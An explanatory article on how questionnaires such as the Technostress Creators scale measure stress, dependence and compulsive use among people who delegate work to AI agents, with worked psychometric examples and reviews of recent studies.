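# Measuring strain and dependence in people who delegate work to AI agents

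## What it means to delegate work to an agent, and what a questionnaire can measure

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task over many steps with limited human input. Delegation means handing a task to an agent while keeping responsibility for the result. Software developers were the first to work this way, and people in other office jobs have begun to do the same.

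Information-systems researchers, who study how people and organisations use computing, have spent about two decades writing questionnaires to measure the harm that workplace technology can do. Some measure technostress, the stress people experience from using information and communication technology. The best-known of these covers five stressors, including techno-invasion, the blurring of the line between work and private life. Other questionnaires measure compulsive use, which a person finds hard to control. These questionnaires were mostly written with email, smartphones and office software in mind. Whether the same questions can detect harm in people who delegate to agents depends on how delegating differs from using a program, what stress is, and how answers are converted into a score.

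### A day with several agents

A developer opens three terminal windows and launches an agent in each. One agent adds a feature to a web page, one looks for a bug on the server, and one writes tests. This setup is common among people who work in parallel. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents side by side, and eight of them said they usually run three sessions.

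Soon the agent on the server bug stops with a question. The developer answers it, goes back to the web page, finds the feature finished, reads through the changes and asks for a dark theme. Meanwhile, the test-writing agent has been waiting for an answer, and the developer hasn't noticed. People in the Microsoft interviews described all of this. One said they used to have idle minutes while code compiled, but with five or six agents running they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Another could not remember what they had told the first agent by the time they got back to it. All 14 reported some overhead from coordinating and monitoring, but the researchers had recruited them for their heavy use, so this is weak evidence about developers in general.

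At six o'clock the developer writes a long instruction for a fourth agent, to move an old module onto a new library, and leaves it running overnight so that she can check the result in the morning. Requests this large are no longer rare. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work, had made at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours. An AI model made these estimates from transcripts. They refer to human working time, and the agent may need far less or may run all night.

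With a word processor, by contrast, the person writes every sentence, and the document doesn't change after they go home. An inbox fills up overnight, but other people fill it, and the person still reads each message and writes each reply. Agents produce output from the developer's own instructions while the developer is elsewhere, and the developer then has to judge it.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Each prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four prompts, so it produced nearly 10,000 words, which the user may not have read.

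Experienced developers do seem to read much of what their agents produce. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 of them at work between August and October 2025. All 13 kept some control over how the agent built the software, and the nine who let the agent make changes within their own area of expertise reviewed every change. Each developer was observed for a single 45-minute session while supervising one task, so we can't tell from this study whether they would keep this up with several agents through a night shift.

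### From use to delegation

For decades, information-systems research centered on "use", in which a person picks up a tool to reach a goal. In a 2021 *MIS Quarterly* article, *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*, Baird and Maruping argued that this tradition treated the human as the only party that acts and software as passive, unable to initiate anything or take on responsibility for an uncertain outcome. They proposed delegation as the concept for software that can do both.

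Their framework has a delegator, who transfers rights and responsibilities for a task, and a proxy, which accepts them. Three mechanisms connect the two. In *appraisal*, the developer judges whether the agent can fix the server bug, and whether it would do so better or faster than the developer. *Distribution* is the handover, either outright or after negotiating rules, such as which files the agent may touch. *Coordination* is the work of watching progress, correcting course and changing the rules after the handover. Svensson and Keller, in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), point out that coordination takes the delegator's time and attention, and that the human usually answers for the result even when the proxy had full responsibility for carrying out the task.

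Svensson and Keller applied the framework to 17 Swedish students who programmed with ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The students did nearly all the coordination, and the software asked for clarification in only a few instances. Two years later, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) starts from a setting where several agents' requests for clarification compete for one person's attention. This changes what a measure of stress has to cover, because the person now receives demands from the software itself, and the number of demands grows with the number of tasks handed over.

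Ordinary chatbots fall between the two concepts. Users of conversational models mostly got information and recommendations and did the work themselves, according to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026). Once a model can act on other systems, using it is already delegation, according to *Delegating or Doing?* (2026). Real products support both kinds of use. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report from OpenAI's usage data that 60.3% of exchanges with Codex and 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT called on an external tool in one week of June 2026. A questionnaire item about "AI" therefore lumps together people who ask for advice and people who have handed over a day's work. Respondents care about the difference. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey of 289 US adults by Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), many were happy for an agent to do large parts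 of a task but wanted to keep oversight or the final decision.

Hours of use are also hard to interpret. Anthropic gives an average of 20 hours a week for Claude Code users, but according to a footnote, this counts the time the agent was running, whatever the person was doing meanwhile. At OpenAI, the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, because the time of overlapping agents adds up. Even an honest answer from that second group to "how many hours a day do you use this technology?" would mean little. Johnston and colleagues themselves expect counts of users, chats and messages to become less informative as agents spread, and suggest tracking running time, concurrency and the complexity of delegated tasks.

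These are still minority habits. Outside OpenAI, about two thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at once in the week that Johnston and colleagues examined. But the minority is large and growing, as weekly users of Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. By late September, OpenAI was reporting over 35 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026).

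### Demand, appraisal, strain

Most research on technostress takes its idea of stress from *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984), by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman. In their transactional model, stress arises from the relationship between a person and an event, when the person judges that a demand taxes or exceeds their ability to cope and puts their well-being at risk.

Suppose the developer's phone buzzes at nine in the evening because the overnight agent has a question. In the *primary appraisal*, the developer judges what is at stake. The question may be unimportant and able to wait, the delay may threaten tomorrow's deadline, or the question may be an interesting problem and so a challenge. In the *secondary appraisal*, the developer judges what can be done, considering whether a laptop is within reach, whether they know the answer, and whether a colleague can take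 over. The developer then copes. They can change the situation, for instance by answering the question or giving the agent fuller instructions next time, or change how they feel about it, for instance by deciding that a lost night does not matter. They then appraise the situation again, and the cycle repeats.

A *stressor* is a demand or condition that a person may judge to exceed what they can cope with. *Strain* is the psychological, physical or behavioural result of stress, such as exhaustion or bad sleep. The agents' questions are a stressor, and if they wear the developer out by Friday, that exhaustion is strain. A stressor does not always lead to strain. Huang and colleagues surveyed 99 experienced developers, who rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at an average of 5.1 out of 6. The respondents came from GitHub projects connected with AI,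 so they leaned towards enthusiasm, but their answers fit the model, in which people can see a stream of questions and half-finished code as a welcome challenge.

A questionnaire about stressors therefore records demands as people perceive them. To find out whether those demands harm people, a researcher has to measure strain separately and test whether the two are correlated. The model also doesn't cover losses that people fail to notice, because in it stress begins with an appraisal. For example, a developer's debugging skill could fade over a year without causing any stress, because the agents debug everything well and the developer never notices the loss.

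### Reliance, dependence and compulsive use

That last case concerns dependence, which everyday speech runs together with two other things.

*Reliance* is using an agent's help or output for a task, whether or not that is wise. A developer who lets an agent write every test relies on it, and may be right to do so.

*Dependence* is being unable, or feeling unable, to do tasks without the agent that one used to do or could have learned to do. It covers the senior developer who can no longer trace a bug unaided and the junior developer who never learned to because an agent always did it first. People can misjudge their own ability. A nervous developer may feel lost without the agent but manage well during an outage, while a confident one may discover in the same outage that they have lost the skill. A questionnaire measures how able people feel, so measuring their actual ability requires a test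 with the agent switched off.

*Compulsive use* is use that a person finds hard to control and continues despite harm, as in reports of developers who cannot stop starting new agents. The sign is a failed attempt at control, such as when a developer resolves to stop at eleven but is still launching tasks at one in the morning, tired and behind on sleep. Hours of use don't show whether use is compulsive, because someone may run agents all day for work and forget about them at the weekend, while someone else may run one agent for an hour each night after repeatedly swearing to stop.

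The three can occur in any combination. So can strain, since a dependent person whose agents work well may feel perfectly relaxed.

### How answers become a score

Nobody can see strain or compulsion directly. Researchers treat each as a *latent variable*, a quantity that they infer from its effects, and the effects they use are answers to *items*: statements such as "I feel drained at the end of a day of checking agents' work", which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The usual model for one person's answer to item $i$ is

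$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the person's level of the latent variable. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer responds to that level, the intercept $\tau_i$ is the expected answer when $\eta = 0$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the answer, such as mood, misreading, or a slip of the mouse. Averaging several items cancels much of this noise, which is why a scale has four or five statements on nearly the same point.

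*Reliability* is the degree to which a score is free of such noise. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of items $k$ and, in its standardised form, on their average correlation $\bar r$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

Five items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.83, and ten such items give 0.91. Papers routinely report values in this range as a sign of quality. However, alpha does not show what the items have in common. Five statements about being busy will have a high alpha under the heading "strain from agents" and still measure busyness.

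*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after, and researchers use several kinds of evidence to support it. For content, they compare the items with the concept. A strain scale for agent work would omit a large part of the job if it had no item on checking output. For structure, they use factor analysis, which groups items by their correlations, to see whether the items cluster as the theory predicts.

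A strain score should rise with other measures of exhaustion and, ideally, predict something outside the questionnaire, such as sick leave. It should also differ from scores for related concepts, a property called *discriminant validity*. If a score for technology overload correlates at 0.9 with a measure of workload, it barely distinguishes technology overload from workload in general.

*Measurement invariance*, finally, is evidence that the items work the same way across groups or over time. Suppose two groups of developers have the same underlying overload and rate the statement "I spend too many hours on work technology". The group without agents counts hours at the keyboard. The group with agents also counts some hours when agents were running, and so answers half a point higher on average. In the equation, $\eta$ is the same for both groups, but the intercept $\tau_i$ differs. A researcher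 who compares the averages will wrongly report that agents cause overload. Equal loadings are enough to compare how the score relates to other variables in each group, but comparing averages also requires equal intercepts. The same problem can arise when one person answers before and after starting to use agents, since the meaning of "using technology" may have shifted.

Even a scale that passes all these checks depends on what respondents notice about themselves. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), on AI agents in financial research, describes an agent that quotes a loan condition word for word from a hundred-page filing. The user reasonably infers that the agent's recommendation takes the condition into account. It may not, but the user would report no trouble. Records of behaviour avoid part of this problem. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), for example, measures delegation from the agent configurations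 that people publish on GitHub. However, these files don't measure the strain of delegating, such as poor sleep.

We can imagine the developer from the start of this section a year later. They are tired from checking agents' work, and they answer agents' questions in bed. They have tried to cut down on evening sessions and failed. They could no longer fix the server bug alone, though they have had no occasion to find that out, and last month they approved a faulty change without noticing the fault. Which of these harms would change their scores on existing questionnaires?

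## The Technostress Creators scale and how it produces a score

Most technostress researchers would give that developer the Technostress Creators scale, a list of 23 statements about technology at work. The scale's idea of stress goes back to Craig Brod, a psychotherapist who began writing about computers and work in the early 1980s.

### From Brod's patients to a survey

Brod defined technostress as the condition of a person or organisation that cannot cope with the demands of running and maintaining computers. His *Hidden Costs Of Computer Technology* (1982) describes a bank that discovered, the day before its first automatic interest payments, that its new program had credited savers with up to twice the interest due. Eight to ten million dollars was due to go out the next morning, so at six in the evening the bank called in the only analyst still on the project. Brod also described an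 analyst being phoned at two in the morning about a crashed program and having to fix it before six.

Brod's 1984 book *Technostress* defined technostress as "a modern disease of adaptation" that people develop when they fail to adjust to new technology in a healthy way. Researchers still quote that definition, though Ariadne's *Managing Technostress in UK Libraries* questions whether "disease" is the right word. In a review of the book, also titled *Technostress*, the computer columnist Thornburg (1984) pointed out that a therapist mostly meets people who are struggling, and accused Brod of extending his patients' quirks to everyone else. Brod had also reported that secretaries with word processors had more to do, because managers now sent letters back until they were perfect. Thornburg replied that the large companies he knew had a backlog before the computers arrived. Neither Brod's cases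 nor Thornburg's own experience could show how common the problem was.

*The Impact of Technostress on Role Stress and Productivity* (Tarafdar, Tu and colleagues, 2007) surveyed technology users in 223 organisations. People who reported more technostress also reported lower productivity and more role stress, which comes from excessive or conflicting demands in a job. The paper offered its questions to organisations as a diagnostic tool. A year later, *The consequences of technostress for end users in organizations* (Ragu-Nathan, Tarafdar and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 608 users and adopted the transactional model of stress. It used "technostress" in its present sense, no longer as the name of a disease, and called the factors that produce it "technostress creators".

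In the 2008 survey, people with higher creator scores were less satisfied with their jobs. Less satisfied people had lower organisational commitment, which is attachment to the employer, and lower continuance commitment, which is staying because leaving would mean losing too much. The paper states that creators "decrease" satisfaction, but its evidence is a structural equation model, which tests whether the correlations in a survey fit a causal order that the researchers assume in advance. People who already dislike their jobs may judge the office software more harshly, and that would produce much the same correlations.

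### Five stressors and three inhibitors

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The item counts below come from *Validation of the Spanish version of the Technostress Creators Scale* (Salazar-Concha, Ficapal-Cusí and colleagues, 2022), which tested a translation on 1,047 Chilean professionals. The sample items appear in *Psychometric properties of telepressure measures in the workplace and private life*, a study of French-speaking employees.

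| Stressor | Condition it covers | Items | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-overload | Technology makes people work more or faster | 5 | "I am forced by this technology to work much faster" |
| Techno-invasion | People feel they must always be reachable, and work runs into private life | 4 | "I feel my personal life is being invaded by this technology" |
| Techno-complexity | People feel their skills are inadequate and must spend time learning | 5 | Not knowing "enough about this technology" to do the job well |
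| Techno-insecurity | People fear losing their job to technology or to a colleague who is better with it | 5 | "I have to constantly update my skills to avoid being replaced" |
| Techno-uncertainty | Technology keeps changing, and people must keep adapting | 4 | "There are constant changes in computer software in our organization" |

Six people who tried out the questionnaire in Chile thought the phrase "this technology" might include the machinery in their workplace, so the researchers replaced it with "ICT", for information and communication technology. Similarly, a developer who uses email, a code editor and four agents may answer the overload items with the agents in mind and the invasion items with email in mind, and the score won't show this. Some researchers have made the items refer to AI, as in *Mental health in the “era” of artificial intelligence*.

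The 2008 paper also introduced *technostress inhibitors*, things an organisation does to reduce the stress. *Validating the Technostress Instrument using a Sample of Chinese Knowledge Workers* (Chen, 2015) lists three. Literacy facilitation helps people learn the technology and share what they know, technical support solves their problems, and involvement facilitation gives them a part in choosing and introducing new systems. Respondents rate inhibitors in separate items, which produce their own score that is not subtracted from the creator score. In the 2008 survey, people who reported more inhibitors were more satisfied and more committed. When Kot tested a Polish version of both scales on 632 people, the items fell into eight groups, matching the five stressors and three inhibitors.

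### From 23 answers to one number

A researcher averages the items within each stressor and then, if they want an overall score, averages the five results. Ficapal-Cusí, Torrent-Sellens and Yuguero Torres (2026), in *Beyond technology usefulness*, did this for 423 physicians in Catalonia. Their averages were 3.37 for overload, 2.71 for invasion, 3.03 for complexity, 2.15 for insecurity and 3.29 for uncertainty, which gives an overall score of 2.91. The items don't count equally because the stressors have different numbers of items. A one-point change on an uncertainty item moves the overall score by 0.05, compared with 0.04 for an overload item.

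The overall score can hide large differences between the five subscales. Suppose our developer scores 4.6 on overload and 4.5 on invasion, but only 1.8 on complexity, 1.6 on insecurity and 2.5 on uncertainty. The overall score is 3.0, the same as for a colleague who ticks the middle box on all 23 items.

To justify a single figure, researchers assume a *second-order factor*. In the previous section's model, a latent variable explained the answers to several items. Here another latent variable, general technostress, explains the levels of the five stressors:

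$$\eta_j = \gamma_j \xi + \zeta_j$$

A person's level of stressor $j$ is $\eta_j$, and their general technostress is $\xi$. The loading $\gamma_j$ is how closely the stressor follows general technostress, and $\zeta_j$ is the part of the stressor unrelated to it. When the variables are standardised, $\gamma_j^2$ is the share of the stressor's variance that general technostress accounts for.

Salazar-Concha and colleagues estimated these loadings. Four were between 0.73 and 0.79, so general technostress accounted for more than half of the variance in overload, invasion, complexity and insecurity. Uncertainty had a loading of 0.35, so general technostress accounted for only about 12% of its variance. A model in which the five stressors simply correlate fit significantly better, and the researchers concluded that their data did not support a general factor. That conclusion may be a little strong.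 The second-order model has fewer free parameters, so it can never fit better than the correlated model, and one standard measure of misfit rose only from 0.054 to 0.058. But the results give little reason to include uncertainty in a total score.

Researchers also disagree about the direction of the relationship between technostress and the five stressors. On the *reflective* reading, general technostress raises all five, and leaving one out loses some precision. On the *formative* reading, the stressors make up technostress the way rent, food and fuel make up the cost of living, and leaving one out changes what the total means. Fischer, Reuter and Riedl (2021), in *The Digital Stressors Scale*, compared the two readings for a newer scale with a similar structure. The reflective version explained 41.5% of the variation in emotional exhaustion and the formative version 43.8%. They called the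 results mostly ambiguous and kept the reflective version, as earlier researchers had done.

This matters because researchers often change the list of stressors. Salazar-Concha and colleagues mention a study of public servants that left out insecurity because their jobs were safe, and a study of 237 salespeople that left out uncertainty. *Can welfare states buffer technostress?* uses five items, one for each stressor. All of these studies report "technostress", but on the formative reading they measured different things. On that reading, a total with no item about supervising agents would also be incomplete for anyone who spends the day supervising them.

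### Two statistics, worked through

Papers usually defend a scale with two figures, which we can calculate for four invented items about agents:

- My agents ask me more questions than I can answer.
- I have more agent output to check than I have time for.
- I take on more tasks because agents make it possible.
- I hurry because my agents finish so quickly.

Four items form six pairs. If the average correlation across the pairs is 0.5, standardised alpha is

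$$\alpha = \frac{4 \times 0.5}{1 + 3 \times 0.5} = \frac{2.0}{2.5} = 0.80$$

If the researcher wrote four more statements of the same kind and gave them to the same people, we would expect scores on the two sets to correlate at about 0.80. Most researchers accept anything above 0.70, but the original four statements, too, might correlate with one another only because busy people agree with all of them.

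A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure a single thing, either, because alpha rises with the number of items. The 23 items in Chile had an average correlation of only 0.29, and some pairs were practically uncorrelated, but the same formula still gives an alpha of 0.90. The Catalan physicians' answers also had an overall alpha of 0.90, which the researchers in that study describe as strong internal consistency. In Chile, an alpha that high is compatible with five stressors that the researchers there thought should stay separate.

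The second figure, *average variance extracted*, uses the loadings from a factor analysis. The square of a standardised loading is the share of an item's variance that the factor explains, and the statistic is the average of these squares. If our four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6,

$$\text{AVE} = \frac{0.64 + 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.36}{4} = \frac{1.98}{4} = 0.495$$

Slightly less than half of the variation in a typical item comes from the factor. The rest is noise or something specific to the item, such as how a person feels about hurrying. The scale therefore just misses the usual threshold of 0.5 for average variance extracted. The same loadings imply an average correlation of 0.49 and an alpha of 0.79, so the same answers pass the test for alpha. The 0.5 threshold is only a convention. If the weakest loading were 0.62 instead of 0.60, the scale would pass without measuring people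 noticeably better. Average variance extracted also doesn't show whether the factor is correctly named.

The real scale's values are close to this threshold. According to the comparison by Salazar-Concha and colleagues, complexity was at 0.49 in the 2007 data. In Chile, complexity was above the threshold at 0.57, but overload (0.48) and insecurity (0.46) were below it.

Researchers also use the figure to test discriminant validity. Under the Fornell-Larcker criterion, a factor should explain more of the variance in its own items than it shares with any other factor. In Chile, overload and invasion correlated at 0.71, so they shared about 50% of their variance, more than the 48% that overload explained in its own items. Insecurity also failed this test against complexity. Some of the overlap comes from particular items. For example, people can agree that they spend less time with their family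 "due to this technology" because it invades their evenings or because it gives them too much work. Chen dropped this item after testing the scale on 221 Chinese workers.

The table's sample item for overload, about having to work much faster, is also weak. Its loading in Chile was 0.37, so overload explained about 14% of the variation in the answers. The researchers suspect that some people took it as praise for technology that lets them manage their time well. That reading could be common among developers who adopted agents to work faster.

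### What a score means

A high score means that a person reports many stressors, but it doesn't show that the stressors have made them ill or tired. In a US survey by Fischer and colleagues, scores on the Technostress Creators scale explained about a third of the variation in emotional exhaustion, so many people had high scores and little exhaustion, or the reverse. Respondents answered both sets of questions in the same session, so their mood that day may have raised the correlation. To avoid this problem, *Supervisor support and virtual leadership moderate the association between technostress creators* (2025) measures strain using levels of the stress hormone cortisol in remote workers' hair and ratings by occupational physicians.

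Some items don't record an appraisal. Fischer and colleagues point to the uncertainty item in the table, about constant changes in software. A person may agree with it and be glad of the changes, because frequent updates remove bugs. This might explain why uncertainty stands apart from the other stressors in the Chilean data. It also makes the averages harder to interpret, since uncertainty had the highest average of the five stressors in the 2007 data and in Chile, and the second highest in Catalonia. An organisation's technostress score may be higher partly because a well-run IT department updates its software often.

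Nobody appears to have published a validated cut-off, a score above which a person probably has a problem. Two 2026 studies of the same 104,175 Spanish workers, *Healthy Lifestyle Behaviors and Technostress* and *Technostress and Insulin Resistance Risk*, use a 15-item version and call averages of 1.0 to 2.0 low, 2.1 to 3.0 moderate, 3.1 to 4.0 high and 4.1 to 5.0 very high. Both state that these bands are practical divisions of the response range without external validation. A worker who gives the middle answer to 13 items and "agree" to the other two has an average of 3.13, which falls in the high band. *Healthy Lifestyle Behaviors and Technostress* combines the top two bands in its regressions, so it would count that worker as having "high-to-very high technostress".

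*Establishing cut-off values on COPSOQ scales using depressive symptoms as criterion* (2026) demonstrates a better way to set cut-offs. It uses the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ), which covers working conditions in general. The researchers followed a random sample of employees in Germany and used depressive symptoms as a criterion from outside the scales. For every possible cut-off, they calculated sensitivity (the share of people with symptoms who score above it) and specificity (the share of people without symptoms who score below it). They then chose the cut-off that minimized the larger of the two error rates, missed cases and false positives.

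Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cut-off of 3.0 on some scale has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.55. It misses 20% of the people with symptoms and wrongly flags 45% of those without. A cut-off of 3.5 has a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.70, so it misses 32% and wrongly flags 30%. Under the rule, 3.5 is the better cut-off because its worse error is 32% rather than 45%. It would still get nearly a third of people wrong, but readers would know its error rates, which nobody knows for the technostress bands.

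Without a cut-off, researchers compare averages. The published averages for invasion are 1.91 in the original US data, 1.65 in Brazil, 2.46 in Chile and 3.17 in China. These averages can't show that technology intrudes most on Chinese workers, though Chen advises companies in China to pay more attention to the problem. Chen's figure is based on three items and the original on four, the wording in Chile is different, and published averages can't establish measurement invariance, meaning that the scale measures the same thing in each country. The relationship with age also varies. Older users scored lower in the 2008 US survey, people in their thirties scored highest in China, and scores rose with age among the Catalan physicians, most of all for complexity. An employer therefore has no good reference group for judging whether a team's score of 3.2 is worrying, especially if the team works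 with agents.

### A longer list of stressors

Fischer and colleagues built the Digital Stressors Scale because they thought changes in technology had made the older inventory outdated. They started with 138 statements in 15 categories, had small groups sort the statements into categories, and then surveyed employed people in the United States in the autumn of 2018. They kept 1,998 of the 3,358 completed questionnaires, removing those from people who rushed, failed attention checks, left many answers blank or gave nearly the same answer throughout. The final scale has 50 items in ten categories, and respondents rate each item from 1 to 7.

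Six of the categories go beyond the older scale: loss of privacy, fear of malicious software and emails, pressure from other people to respond, technology of little use, poor technical support, and unreliability. Readers may misinterpret "invasion", which in the new scale means invasion of privacy, while the blurring of work and private life falls under "conflicts". Most of the wording includes a judgement. For example, a respondent agrees that they lose "too much time due to technical malfunctions", whereas an older item might only cover whether malfunctions occur.

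Unreliability is the most useful addition for people who delegate to agents. One of its items covers encountering unexpected behaviour too often, so someone whose agent rewrote the wrong module could at least report this. But the items describe unreliable programs as breaking down or responding slowly, which users notice, while an agent can also return a plausible but wrong result that the user may miss.

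Fischer and colleagues removed five of the original categories: boredom, lack of control, costs in time and effort, lack of involvement, and role stress. The items within these categories weren't statistically consistent enough. They had described boredom as a risk of work that runs at a machine's pace and pushes tasks towards automation, and lack of control as a loss of say over one's own working day. A developer who waits for agents all afternoon could experience both.

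The new scale explained exhaustion somewhat better than the older one, and adding it to the older scale increased the explained variation by about four percentage points. But scores on the two scales correlated at 0.923, so both put respondents in nearly the same order. Someone with limited survey time could defend using the older scale's 23 items. The correlation comes from American employees in 2018, though, and unreliability might separate people more clearly when they spend much of their work dealing with agents' mistakes. Fischer and colleagues recommend regular updates.

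### Good stress, and stressors in combination

The five stressors cover only threatening demands, so a developer who finds it exhilarating to run four agents and one who finds it dull could both score 1 on all five. *Techno-eustress creators* (Tarafdar, Stich and colleagues, 2024) presents a separate scale for *techno-eustress*, the good stress of technology that challenges and motivates people in their work. Its four dimensions are the push to become more competent (techno-mastery), to take control of one's work (techno-autonomy), to use connections with colleagues for feedback and support (techno-relatedness), and to make the work more interesting (techno-enrichment). The evidence comes from 35 people in two qualitative studies and 980 respondents in three surveys across four European countries.

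The researchers give the example of analytics software that is hard to use but drives someone to become an expert at predicting product demand. Here complexity, which the older scale treats as a stressor, produces a benefit. A study that used both scales could show whether developers who say they enjoy agents, as most did in the survey by Huang and colleagues, also report overload. The two are compatible, since a motivated person can still work too late. One weakness is that the definition of techno-eustress creators already includes a positive judgement, so a correlation with satisfaction is less surprising than it looks.

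Pflügner, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing Technostress*, make a different criticism. They object to adding up stressors or studying them one at a time, arguing that the effect of one stressor depends on the others. They illustrate this with Ben, an invented teleworker whose colleagues interrupt him all day and who fears that automation will take his job. The interruptions stop him making progress, which feeds the fear, and the fear makes the interruptions more exhausting. He may cope better if a third stressor, being contacted in the evening, is absent. In another version, his evenings are free, but heavy demands from new tools and constant software changes exhaust him anyway.

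To look for such patterns, they surveyed 166 full-time employees and used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. The method turns each score into a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Someone might belong to the set "high overload" with 0.9, to "high invasion" with 0.8, and to "low complexity" with 0.7. Their membership in the combination of all three is the smallest of these, 0.7. The researcher then tests whether people who belong to the combination also belong to "high burnout". With $x_i$ as person $i$'s membership in the combination and $y_i$ as their membership in high burnout,

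$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i x_i}$$

If three people have values of 0.7 and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.8 and 0.5, the numerator is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.8, the denominator is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.1, and the consistency is 0.86. Researchers commonly look for a consistency of about 0.8 before they treat a combination as sufficient for the outcome.

Pflügner and colleagues found four combinations of high and low stressors that led to high burnout and one that led to low job performance. In some, a low level of one stressor buffered the effect of others. This could explain why a company that reduces only one stressor, say by limiting evening messages, sometimes sees no improvement. It is also a reason to report our developer's five scores separately, because the developer and the colleague have the same overall score of 3.0 but very different combinations.

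I would not rely on the particular combinations yet. Five stressors that are each either high or low allow 32 combinations, so 166 people average about five per combination, and correlations between stressors will leave some combinations almost empty. The method also requires deciding which scores count as "high", and this scale has no validated threshold for that.

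## What happens when technostress items are reworded for AI

Researchers usually measure stress from AI by taking the statements of the Technostress Creators scale, or of a similar scale for students, and replacing "technology" with "AI". Sari, Dahlan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Induced Technostress*, reviewed 32 studies from 2019 to 2025. Most surveyed people at a single point in time, and the studies generally measured AI stress through the old stressors, such as overload, complexity, uncertainty and insecurity.

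*Generative AI technostress and learning engagement among Chinese university students* replaced "technology" with "generative AI tools for learning", added examples such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and stated that the "intended psychological meaning" stayed the same. One of the resulting items is about often finding the functions of generative AI difficult to understand. That complaint fits a learning platform full of menus better than a chatbot, which has little more than a text box and where the hard part is knowing whether the answer is right. *Profiles and transitions of psychological adaptation in AI-assisted Japanese language learning* applies the same light rewording to 22 items covering all five stressors.

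For *Mental health in the “era” of artificial intelligence*, Daniela-Elena Lițan, a psychologist in Timișoara, gave 217 Romanian adults a version that later researchers have followed. Cronbach's alpha for the five subscales ran from 0.81 to 0.91, so the items within each subscale were still consistent after the rewording. But 40 of the respondents were students, three were unemployed and two had retired, and it is hard to know what being forced by AI to work faster meant to them. In *The Impact of Technostress Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, Lițan's other study from 2025, six of the 23 items count towards overload and three towards invasion. The Chilean researchers counted five and four. The two studies apparently put one item in different subscales, so researchers using the same scale can add up different answers. Lițan lists the lack of a validated scale for AI among the limitations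 of the work.

### What people report when asked openly

Researchers can check whether the five stressors still cover people's difficulties by asking people to describe those difficulties in their own words and comparing the answers with the stressors. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Technostress in the Age of AI* with 121 software professionals in 26 countries. Their questionnaire contains the five stressors, reworded much as Lițan reworded them, and three open questions about difficulties with AI. They have published the open answers first. Two researchers coded these independently, without using the stressors as categories, and only then compared the themes with the scale.

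When asked about stressful experiences, 63 people described software that had become harder to understand, control or maintain, and 59 described extra work, much of it checking and correcting what the AI had produced. One person spent longer reviewing plausible but faulty code than it would have taken to write the feature. Thirteen reported no difficulty or said AI had made work easier. The researchers matched the themes to overload, complexity, uncertainty and insecurity, which is decent evidence that these four old stressors still apply to people who work with AI.

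Techno-invasion did not appear, possibly because the questions were about software development work and never mentioned evenings or family. All 121 respondents also had hybrid or remote arrangements, so many of them work at home and may have lost the boundary between work and home years ago. Respondents were asked for bad experiences, and 102 of them came from a paid survey panel, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common AI stress is.

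Högemann, Hein and colleagues (2025), in *Technostress and generative AI in the workplace*, instead asked 15 young professionals about each old stressor. The researchers judged from each interview whether the person agreed, disagreed or was neutral. No stressor had majority agreement. Five people agreed on overload, five on complexity, four on uncertainty and four on invasion. Nobody agreed on insecurity, and 13 rejected it.

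That last result seems at odds with the survey of software professionals, in which 55 of 121 described worries about whether software careers would remain viable. Occupation doesn't explain the difference well, because all four IT employees in the German study also rejected insecurity. The interviewers had asked whether generative AI threatened the person's "role or job security", while the survey asked about concerns for a future career. Someone can feel safe in their current job and still doubt that there will be another. The survey also came later, after AI had improved, and comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of time from the effect of the question.

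Many interview passages fitted none of the five stressors. People talked about unreliable output, unclear rules on data and copyright, losing skills, and jobs that shift towards supervision. One person in research and development missed the small tasks that AI had taken over, because they had been a mental rest. Another, in IT, expected to have ten projects at once if the job became monitoring.

Other interview studies have added stressors. Tronnier, Pomrehn and Navakumaran (2025), in *Motivated or Overwhelmed?*, spoke to 20 people in marketing and sales and proposed "techno-intransparency", a stressor concerning systems that users cannot see into. They also found that the same demand could be a threat to one person and a welcome challenge to another, depending on the task and the employer's support. Kwon, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating AI-induced Technostress and Coping Strategies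 of Professionals*, held focus groups with 19 professionals from various fields and identified seven AI stressors. They classified coping strategies by whether people tackle the problem or the feeling, and by whether they lean towards AI or towards what is distinctively human.

### Answerable for code one did not write

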